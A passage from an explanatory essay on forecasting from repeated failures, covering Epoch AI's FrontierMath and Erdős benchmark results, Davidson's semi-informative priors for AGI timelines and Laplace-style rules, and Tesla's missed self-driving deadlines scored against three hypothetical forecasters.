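The second run solved about 8% of the problems that the first had missed. The last 16 runs together solved four more problems. Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems, however many times it ran. But Epoch AI couldn't rule out that the total would keep growing very slowly without limit.

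Epoch AI picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. This makes it unlikely that a few dozen more attempts would have solved many of the remaining problems, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could never solve them. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model has an even chance of getting each step right. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 attempts, and would have an 88% chance of failing all 132 attempts that these problems received.

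Trying other models helped more, mostly because one of them could search the web. Without such a difference, switching models was nearly the same as repeating the trial with the same model. Epoch AI pooled all its runs, which covered models from several developers, and found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. It sorted the runs into six groups, and at least two groups had solved 140 of the 165 problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool with web search, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs.

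Epoch AI estimated that, even with generous allowances for further runs, the share of problems solved by at least one of these models would level off below 70%. It also allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that were valid but that none of the models was expected to solve.

### The same tiers in 2026

The original problems give the cleanest comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, or about 145 problems. The 32 runs of GPT-5 had together solved 134, so GPT-5.4 Pro must have solved at least about 11 that GPT-5 never did. Judging by its last 16 runs, another run of GPT-5 would have added about a quarter of a problem on average.

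The 145 could all be among the 165 that some model had already solved. In 2025, Epoch AI had suggested watching for this overlap, because it separates solving old problems more reliably from solving new ones. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems, but only one of the 18 had never been solved by any model before. For that problem, it apparently found a shortcut in a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Ten further runs of the standard GPT-5.4 solved one more new problem, bringing the total ever solved by any model to 20.

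Before GPT-5.4, models had solved 18 of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those 18 and one of the other 30. These are small numbers from one release, but they fit Epoch AI's view that after a model solves a problem once, later models will probably solve it reliably. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, had solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

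Later scores need more caution because Epoch AI changed the test. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in those tiers, a much larger share than the 10% error rate it had allowed for in 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* then put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3. Comparing that score with the earlier 70% limit can't show how far the models improved, because the 128 problems corrected or removed could in principle include all 125 that were unsolved in 2025, although that is very unlikely.

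Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and seven removals, 19 changes in all. After GPT-5.4, 28 private problems remained unsolved, so at least nine of them carried over unchanged. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the new version, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. Even if the one it missed was among those nine, Astra solved at least eight sound problems that no model Epoch AI tried, up to and including GPT-5.4, had solved.

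A forecaster who used GPT-5.4 Pro's one new success out of 30 as each later model's chance of solving a remaining problem would have been badly wrong. At 3% per release, she would have expected ten more releases to solve only about a quarter of them.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI also tests models on problems without known answers, and it added a new set in September 2026. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős problems, chose ones he thought important and difficult. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

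In the benchmark run, five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Even that count depended on the budget. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the model's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and Astra's failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. Astra had also disproved a third conjecture in this run, Erdős's problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score because its true cost of $405 exceeded their limit.

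Epoch AI made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These brought the total to five problems and the cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. They don't count towards the 3%, but they show how unevenly the successes were distributed.

| Problem | Successful attempts, all runs |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
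| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other problems, two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 |

That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the successes would have been spread over about 13 problems instead of five. This is only a rough test, because budgets and set-ups varied and some problems got more attempts than others. But a difference in budget can hardly explain why one problem was solved in all six attempts while 56 were never solved.

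Three or so failures are much weaker evidence about a problem than GPT-5's 132 were. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about an even chance of failing three times in a row. Concluding that the 56 would stay beyond AI for long would have been a mistake, as results soon showed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. OpenAI published many of the 12 additional solutions in a single release of over 700 proofs. The list includes solutions from any source, and a larger budget may account for some of them, so the increase from five to 17 doesn't measure what a new model added.

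### Why a new model is not another draw

When one model attempts a problem repeatedly, its probability p of solving that problem stays the same, and a failure can only lower our estimate of p. A new model changes p, possibly from zero to nearly one. GPT-5's failures are therefore good evidence of how it would do on a 33rd run, but weaker evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do.

Sometimes a stronger model performs like a weaker one given more attempts. Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale, for models of different sizes from the same family. The curves had about the same shape, but the stronger models' curves were further to the left. A stronger model solved in a few attempts what a weaker one needed many to solve, as if the weaker model's attempts had been multiplied by a constant. If releases always worked like this, an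 older model's rare successes would show which problems its successor will solve every time, and Tier 4 gives some support for that.

On the programming contest problems, by contrast, the Pythia models solved nothing in 10,000 attempts per problem, so multiplying their success rate by a constant would still give zero. Gemma-2B, from another family, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Size can't explain the difference, because the largest Pythia has about six times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Gemma-2B. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code. If so, a larger Pythia trained on the same data might also have failed, while different data could have produced the first successes.

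A forecaster can use this before a release. If the current model succeeds at a task once in 50 attempts, the next one has a good chance of doing it routinely, and a 20% chance per generation is probably too low. If the current model has never succeeded in thousands of attempts, she has learned that more attempts won't help, and her forecast for the next generation should depend mainly on what its developer will change.

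## Davidson's forecast of AGI from past failures alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to forecast AGI from little more than the fact that it hasn't yet arrived. AI research has only one history, so we can't count how often it produces AGI. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker whose forecasting contest came up earlier. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not yet exist. Davidson asked what chance they should give AGI of arriving by the end of 2036.

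Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central estimate was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. To produce these estimates, he had to work out how much a long run of failures should lower a forecast.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p, and took every value of p between 0 and 1 to be equally likely beforehand. For an event that has failed to happen in n trials, his rule of succession gives

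chance on the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2).

This formula came up earlier, for a benchmark whose problems had chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here the even spread describes what we believe about a single unknown chance, but the arithmetic is the same. After n failures, each value of p keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2).

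The rule is easy to remember if you add two imaginary trials to the real ones, one a success and one a failure. After n real failures, one of the n + 2 trials is a success.

Davidson first applied the rule to AGI with a year as the trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on down to 1/81 for 2036. The chance that all 16 years fail is

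65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecast that starts out far too optimistic will usually still be too optimistic after decades of failure. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he added the example of the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, which by this rule had an even chance of collapsing within a year.

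The problem is the even spread of probability over p. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this makes p as likely to fall between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many processes rarely succeed.

The forecast also depends on the length of a trial, which it shouldn't, because the forecaster's choice of trial length doesn't affect AI research. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the first n trials all fail is 1 ÷ (n + 1). The chance of AGI within the first ten years is therefore 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and over 99% with one-month trials.

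### A rule that doesn't depend on the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, tried to fix the problem of trial length. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of staying quiet. The other counts ten failed one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into N equal trials gives (N + 1) ÷ (2N + 1), which approaches 50% as N grows.

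Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. If an event hasn't happened during a period of length T, then

chance that it doesn't happen during the next t = 1 ÷ (1 + t/T).

If an event happened S times during a fixed period T, the chance that it does not happen in the next t is T/(T + t) raised to the power S + 1. They also derived a formula of this form by assuming that events arrive at an unknown average rate λ, with a prior proportional to 1/λ. They chose this prior because it stays the same whether time is measured in months or years. It gives no usable answer when no events have been recorded, so they add one imaginary success, as Laplace's rule does.

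For AGI, T is 64 years and t is 16, so the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, and the forecast is again 20%. So many years had passed by 2020 that the length of a trial hardly mattered. Even with 16-year trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/6, or 17%. The new rule removes the dependence on trial length, which was a serious fault in 1956 but a minor one by 2020, and does not correct the excessive optimism. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives too high a chance of success when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. In such cases they recommend using background information and refer readers to Davidson's method.

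### Choosing where to start and how fast to learn

Davidson kept the idea of a constant unknown chance but let the forecaster choose two numbers. One is the first-trial probability, f, which expresses how hard the goal looked before anyone tried. The other is the number of virtual successes, v, which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failures,

chance on the next trial = v ÷ (v/f + n).

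Laplace's rule is the case where f is ½ and v is 1.

The formula comes from a beta distribution, one of a family of curves that describe belief about a chance p between 0 and 1. Its height at each p is proportional to

pᵛ⁻¹(1 − p)ʷ⁻¹,

where w is the number of virtual failures. The average of p is v ÷ (v + w). Setting this equal to f gives v + w = v/f. A failure has probability 1 − p, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the curve by 1 − p, which simply adds 1 to w. After n failures the average is v ÷ (v + w + n), which is the formula above.

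A large v puts nearly all the weight close to f, so failures barely change the estimate. As v approaches infinity, the chance stays at f however many failures occur, which is what a forecaster assumes when she gives every release the same probability. With a very small v, p is probably close to either 0 or 1, so a single failure makes it almost certain that p is close to 0.

Davidson chose v by asking which changes in a person's estimate seemed reasonable. Suppose someone begins with a 1/100 chance of AGI per year and sees 50 failures. With v = 0.1, her estimate drops to 1/600, which he thought far too large a change because 50 failures in a row are not very surprising when the chance of success is 1/100. With v = 10, it drops only to 1/105, and even 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, which he thought too small a change. With v = 1, it drops to 1/150. He preferred values between 0.5 and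 1, and mostly used 1.

The same choice arises in the example of four releases with a 20% chance for the first. With f = 0.2 and v = 1, the chances are 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, each assuming that the earlier releases failed. All four fail with probability

4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 4/8,

so the chance of at least one success is 50%. If all four do fail, the fifth release has a chance of 1/9, or 11%. The table shows how much depends on v.

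| Virtual successes, v | Chances for releases 1 to 4 | At least one success in four | Fifth release, after four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 59% | 20% |
| 10 | 20%, 19.6%, 19.2%, 18.9% | 58% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 20%, 16.7%, 14.3%, 12.5% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 20%, 14.3%, 11.1%, 9.1% | 45% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 20%, 6.7%, 4.0%, 2.9% | 30% | 2.2% |

With v = 1, the forecast is almost the same as the one from the earlier forecaster who thought each release had either a 35% or a 5% chance. The two forecasts would differ noticeably after a much longer run of failures, because her estimate can never fall below 5%, while the beta distribution's keeps falling towards zero.

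### The calendar-year forecast, step by step

Davidson estimated f from the records of other difficult projects. He listed 11 cases in which an established field of science or engineering set out to build an ambitious technology and succeeded, taking a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the fields that failed, he used a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within 100 years. With v = 1, this gives f = 1/300. Notable unsolved mathematical conjectures gave a similar figure, with about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year.

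Other comparisons suggested upper limits. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which implied an f below about 1/130. And if f were above 1/100, the same method applied to every transformative technology now in development would predict more breakthroughs than he thought believable. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is the resulting forecast for 2036.)

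With f = 1/300, v = 1 and 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1 ÷ (300 + 64), or 1/364. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and after 15 failures it is 1/379 for 2036. The chance of no AGI in any of the 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of f.

| First-trial probability | Chance for 2021, after 64 failures | Share of the original chance left | AGI by 2036 |
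|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 3% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 44% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 61% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 82% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 94% | 1.5% |

When v is 1, it takes 1/f failures to halve the chance. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year should have changed her mind almost completely by 2020. Those 64 years without AGI should have barely moved the estimate of someone who expected it to take centuries.

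This undercuts the common argument that AGI must be unlikely soon because people have been trying for so long. In this model, a forecast of 1% or 2% for 2036 comes almost entirely from a low f, which means assuming, before any research began, that AGI would be extremely hard. The failures do more to limit high forecasts. With yearly trials from 1956 and v = 1, no choice of f gives more than 20% for 2036.

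A beta distribution allows p to be tiny but gives no weight to exactly zero, so it implies that AGI will eventually arrive if people keep trying. Davidson therefore added a separate probability that AGI is impossible. If that probability starts at 20% and f is 1/300, 64 failures raise it to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 drops from 4.2% to 3.2%. With f at 1/10, the same failures raise it to 67%, and the forecast drops from 18% to 5.9%. The effect is larger with the higher f because failures are stronger evidence of impossibility when success was expected sooner.

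### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

A calendar-year trial treats 1960 and 2020 as equal attempts, although far more people were working on AI in 2020, with far better computers. Davidson also used two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. The other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI would take. On this scale, going from 100 researcher-years to 200 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

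Each new kind of trial needs its own first-trial probability. For researcher-years, Davidson assumed that his calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. A year of AI research at that rate contains as many trials as about 2.5 years in an ordinary field, so the 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40. The forecast is then 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. (The 8% is his; the conversion into ordinary years is a simplified version of his calculation.)

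To use compute in his forecast, Davidson had to convert between research and computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He assumed that the price of compute would fall 100-fold by 2036 and that the most expensive training run would then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. His central inputs gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 in the cheaper scenario and 13% in the more expensive one.

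Davidson averaged these results with others based on the computation a human brain performs or the computation evolution needed to produce one. Some of those methods count failures only from the point when compute reached a level he linked to running a human brain, so they leave out most of the early failures and give higher forecasts. The average for compute was 15%.

| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
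|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For the overall forecast, Davidson gave each kind of trial a starting weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He arrived at the 8% by then reducing the weight of any version that had predicted AGI before 2020, in proportion to how wrong it had been.

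### How many compute trials have passed since 2020

A tenfold increase in compute makes about 231 trials, because 1.01²³¹ is about 10. The largest training run Davidson knew of was GPT-3's, at about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is 3.8 × 10²⁶, which is nearly 1,300 times as much and makes about 720 trials. Only a new record counts, and GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so it probably adds none. Any larger run since GPT-4.5 would add to the total, so 720 is a minimum.

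Davidson's cheaper scenario allowed for about 770 trials from 2020 to 2036, but developers got through more than 90% of them in less than five years.

With an exchange rate of five, Davidson's inputs imply a first-trial probability of about 1 in 6,300 for a 1% increase in compute, and about 4,100 failed trials by 2020. The chance that the next trial would succeed was then about 1 in 10,400. After another 720 failures, it is about 1 in 11,100, only 6% lower. The failures since 2020 are weak evidence about how hard AGI is, because thousands of trials had already failed and the model gave quick success a low probability from the start.

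The forecast for 2036 drops much further, because most of the expected trials are used up. In the cheaper scenario only about 50 remain, giving a 0.5% chance. In the more expensive one about 750 remain, giving a chance of about 6%, half of what it was in 2020. The cheaper scenario is hardly credible now, because compute would have to almost stop growing. If growth continues, each further tenfold increase in compute starts with a chance of about 2%. Anyone using this version therefore has to forecast compute growth first, and an error in that forecast matters more than the exact number of past failures.

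### Was there ever a first trial?

A forecaster can calculate the "first-trial probability", f, from how likely AGI seemed within the first 100 years of AI research. This spares her from estimating f directly, which can seem odd because AI research didn't begin with a single attempt that might have produced AGI. If she keeps the same 100-year judgment but uses trials of a month instead of a year, f drops from 1/300 to about 1/3,600, there are twelve times as many trials, and the forecast for 2036 is still 4.2%.

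She also has to choose a date from which to count failures, but that choice matters less than it seems. With v = 1, someone who began with f = 1/10 and has seen ten failures now gives the next trial a 1/20 chance of success. Someone who began with f = 1/20 and has seen no failures gives it the same chance, and both will respond to further failures in the same way. When f is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.8% if she counts from 2000 and 2.3% if she counts from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols.

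Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would reduce the chance to 0.2%, but that gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the forecast was around 3%. The start date matters more for a forecaster who starts with a high f, because the earlier failures she leaves out would have lowered her estimate. With researcher-year trials, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the high estimate from 15% to 25%.

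### If the chance changes over time

A reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected that AGI should become more likely over time because technology improves. In the formula, however, the chance per trial can only fall. Counting trials by researchers or compute partly answers the objection, because a year with more effort then contains more trials, but the chance per trial still falls.

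Davidson tested models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. The chance of completing them all in a given year starts very low, rises for decades and then slowly falls, which is more realistic than a peak in 1956. He adjusted each model to give about a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years. The forecast for 2036 was 4.2% with one requirement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because additional requirements make early success less likely, which shifts more of the 25% chance to later years.

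These results are similar because the models treat the number of remaining requirements as unknown, and allow that only one might be left. The forecast would depend heavily on that number if it were known. If each requirement has a first-trial probability of 50% and has gone unmet since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Davidson admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that he tried only a few models of this kind.

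His formula also can't represent the belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive before some known limit. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ calculations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. She may want to spread her belief evenly over the powers of ten in between, but a beta distribution with v = 1 would put more than half of it below 10²³. For such cases Davidson recommends an even spread, under which each failure raises the chance of success at the next step, as in the desk-drawer example. His own version ran from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ calculations and reserved a 20% chance that AGI needs more. It gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 in the cheaper scenario and 29% in the more expensive one, about twice the results of his formula.

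### Evidence other than failure

The person in isolation knows that AGI hasn't arrived but has no idea what AI can do. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI's abilities so that people could start with his forecast and adjust it using other evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems of the time were clearly far from AGI. He calculated that the central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% for readers who ruled out AGI by 2025.

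Such a drop comes mostly from having fewer years left in which AGI could arrive, and very little from learning that AGI is harder than expected. In the calendar-year version with f = 1/300, five more failures up to the end of 2025 lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%, as 11 years remain instead of 16. Removing those five years from the forecast without counting them as failures would give practically the same figure.

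By 2026, the evidence that Davidson's method leaves out supported a higher estimate. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath doesn't make it AGI by Davidson's definition, so his method counts its release year as a failure, just as it counts 1957. A forecaster who lowered her estimate for that reason would be ignoring more informative evidence, which is what the system could do. Davidson says that a forecast of this kind isn't useful when much better evidence exists, and gives the example of an iPhone whose release date Apple has already announced. AGI has no such date, but a forecaster who can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving should give that measurement more weight than the number of years it has failed to arrive.

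## Tesla's self-driving versions and their missed deadlines

Tesla's attempt to build self-driving cars has produced about a decade of dated predictions, a series of software versions and clear outcomes. This makes it easier to learn from than forecasts of AGI, which nobody can yet check against the result. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been predicting dates for self-driving since 2013, and most of them have passed.

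Tesla first sold driver-assistance software called Autopilot, and later a more ambitious package called Full Self-Driving (FSD). The industry grades such systems from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road. At Level 4, it drives itself under set conditions, such as within one city, and at Level 5 it drives itself anywhere. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) describes a debate over whether FSD is "effectively" Level 4 or still Level 2.

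### One test for every deadline

Musk has often described the goal as falling asleep in the car and waking up at the destination, including in 2014 and 2017, and in April 2025 he called it "the acid test". We can therefore use his test and count the capability as achieved when ordinary owners in at least one American state can sleep through a trip in their own Tesla with the company's approval. We require only one state because cautious regulators elsewhere could block a capability that works.

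The table lists his main predictions and the newest version in customers' cars at the time.

| Date | Newest version | Claim | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | None that steered itself | Owners could "go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | 2023 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | Autopilot 7 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 2017 | Missed |
| Jan 2016 | Autopilot 7 | Owners could summon a car "from across the country" | 2018 | Missed |
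| Oct 2016 | Autopilot 8 | Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | 2017 | Missed, and no such drive by then |
| May 2017 | Autopilot 8 | Sleeping at the wheel in "about two years" | 2019 | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | Autopilot, software version 9 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed, with no robotaxis at all |
| Jul 2020 | Autopilot, software version 10 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy" | 2020 | Missed; a few drivers got a supervised test version in October |
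| Jan 2021 | First FSD Beta | "reliability in excess of a human" | 2021 | Missed |
| Apr 2022 | FSD Beta 10 | Software and cameras as good as a human: "we will achieve that this year" | 2022 | Missed; all North American buyers got the supervised version in November |
| Jul 2023 | FSD Beta 11 | "full self-driving, maybe what you would call four or five" | 2023 | Missed |
| Oct 2024 | FSD 12 | "unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | 2025 | Missed; Austin robotaxis carried monitors |
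| Apr 2025 | FSD 13 | Sleeping in the car "in many cities in the US" | 2025 | Missed |
| Apr 2025 | FSD 13 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Late 2026 | Texas had authorised 811 by October |
| Dec 2026 | FSD 15 | "99% confident" that unsupervised driving will work anywhere on Earth | 2027 | Open |

These deadlines fall in ten different years, eight of which are over (2017 to 2023, and 2025). Tesla failed the sleep test in all eight. The same test applies to every claim, although some were about something else, such as a demonstration drive or a fleet of taxis.

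Musk did better with dates a few weeks away. Fortune (2025) reported in June that he expected a Tesla to drive itself from the factory to a buyer's home on 28 June, and that a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, would also start soon. Both happened on time, though the robotaxis had a Tesla employee on board.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The Austin service opened on 22 June 2025 to invited passengers. A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car and could press a button to stop it. In September, Musk said the monitors should be gone by the end of the year, but they weren't. The first paying passengers without a monitor rode on 22 January 2026. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reported that the rest of the fleet still had monitors and that observers saw a chase car following the cars without them.

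Expansion was slow at first. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* counted at most eight cars running without monitors, and by March only four of them seemed to be in use. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. By October, Texas had authorised 362 Model Ys and 449 Cybercabs (two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals) to drive unsupervised, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). By December the service ran without monitors in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco area still had safety drivers.

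Owners still can't use unsupervised driving in their own cars. Tesla began releasing FSD 15 on 21 November 2026, and UA.News' *Musk backs discount for Tesla owners transferring driver-assistance package* notes that it still needs constant supervision. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, expects unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. Regulation doesn't explain most of the delay. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that Elluswamy admitted in October that the main obstacles to expanding the robotaxi service were still technological, though he thought they might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

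Cybercab sales could still complicate the verdict on 2026 before the year ends. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs that month. He was cautious about selling more because owners would need software to rescue a car that got stuck. A buyer might well be able to sleep in a Cybercab, but a few buyers aren't "ordinary owners", so 2026 will almost certainly be another miss. If the test had said "any customer", the forecaster would have trouble deciding whether it had been met.

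### Three ways to forecast the next deadline

Imagine three forecasters who each estimate, at the start of every year with a deadline, the chance that Tesla will pass the sleep test that year. Ann always says 80%, because each version is better than the last and the company sounds sure of itself. Ben uses Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson tried on AGI, and counts each year with a missed deadline as one failed trial. Cora ignores the deadlines and looks at how far Teslas have driven passengers with nobody supervising. If a year starts with practically no such miles, she says 5%. (The 80% and 5% are invented.)

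| Deadline year | Ann | Ben | Cora | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80% | 50% | 5% | Miss |
| 2018 | 80% | 33% | 5% | Miss |
| 2019 | 80% | 25% | 5% | Miss |
| 2020 | 80% | 20% | 5% | Miss |
| 2021 | 80% | 17% | 5% | Miss |
| 2022 | 80% | 14% | 5% | Miss |
| 2023 | 80% | 12.5% | 5% | Miss |
| 2025 | 80% | 11% | 5% | Miss |
| 2026 | 80% | 10% | 5% | Almost certainly a miss |
| 2027 | 80% | 9% if 2026 is a miss | Well above 5% | Open |

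A common way to score such forecasts is to count an arrival as 1 and a miss as 0, square the gap between each forecast and the result, and take the average. A perfect score is 0. Over the eight completed years, Ann scores 0.64, Ben 0.07 and Cora 0.0025. Ann's forecasts implied that eight misses in a row had a chance of less than 1 in 390,000, while Ben's implied a chance of 1 in 9.

Ann clearly did worst. Choosing between Ben and Cora is harder, because Cora's 5% is easy to pick with hindsight. Pessimists also score well on a record without a single success. Someone who said 0% every year would have a perfect score but would not help predict when the capability will arrive.

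Under a looser test, which requires only that paying passengers ride without a monitor in the car, Tesla missed in the same eight years and passed in January 2026. Over those nine years, Ann scores 0.57 and Ben 0.15. Ben's average is still better than Ann's, but he gave the capability only a 10% chance in the year it arrived. Cora scores 0.10 even if she stays at 5% for 2026. She had some reason to go higher, because Tesla had begun testing cars without monitors in December 2025, but that gave her only a few weeks' notice.

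Tracking the miles between interventions, when the human driver has to take over, might have given earlier notice. In 2017, Musk said that nobody should be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashes once in a thousand times. If a trip is ten miles, that is one crash every 10,000 miles, while human drivers have roughly one every 200,000, including crashes not reported to the police. A car could therefore go from failing every ten miles to failing every 10,000, a thousandfold improvement, and still be too unsafe to sleep in each year. Ben would see only the same missed goal each year, while a forecaster with good data would see that the car had made most of the necessary progress.

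Such data aren't public for the whole period. Tesla says FSD 15 is 25 times better in safety-critical situations, according to DonanımHaber's *Tesla'dan FSD için heyecanlandıran açıklama*, but the ratio doesn't help much without the previous version's failure rate. If that version failed every 1,000 miles, the new one would fail every 25,000, which is far worse than human drivers, but if it failed every 10,000, the new one would fail every 250,000 and already be better than them. Interventions are also an imperfect measure, because some drivers take over out of nervousness, and a careful driver may prevent a crash the car would have had alone.

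Figures for cars without drivers are more useful, but they cover less than a year. Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports Tesla's own total of 10 million driverless miles by December, and the company's statement that the service injured nobody between 22 January and 18 October. The cars had driven roughly three million unsupervised miles by 18 October. If they injured someone once every three million miles on average, there would be a 37% chance of no injuries over that distance. In March, Jalopnik wrote that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing four times as often as human drivers, and most of those cars had monitors who could stop them. The later record looks better, but three million miles is too little to establish how safe the cars are.

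### What Waymo's success says about Tesla's failures

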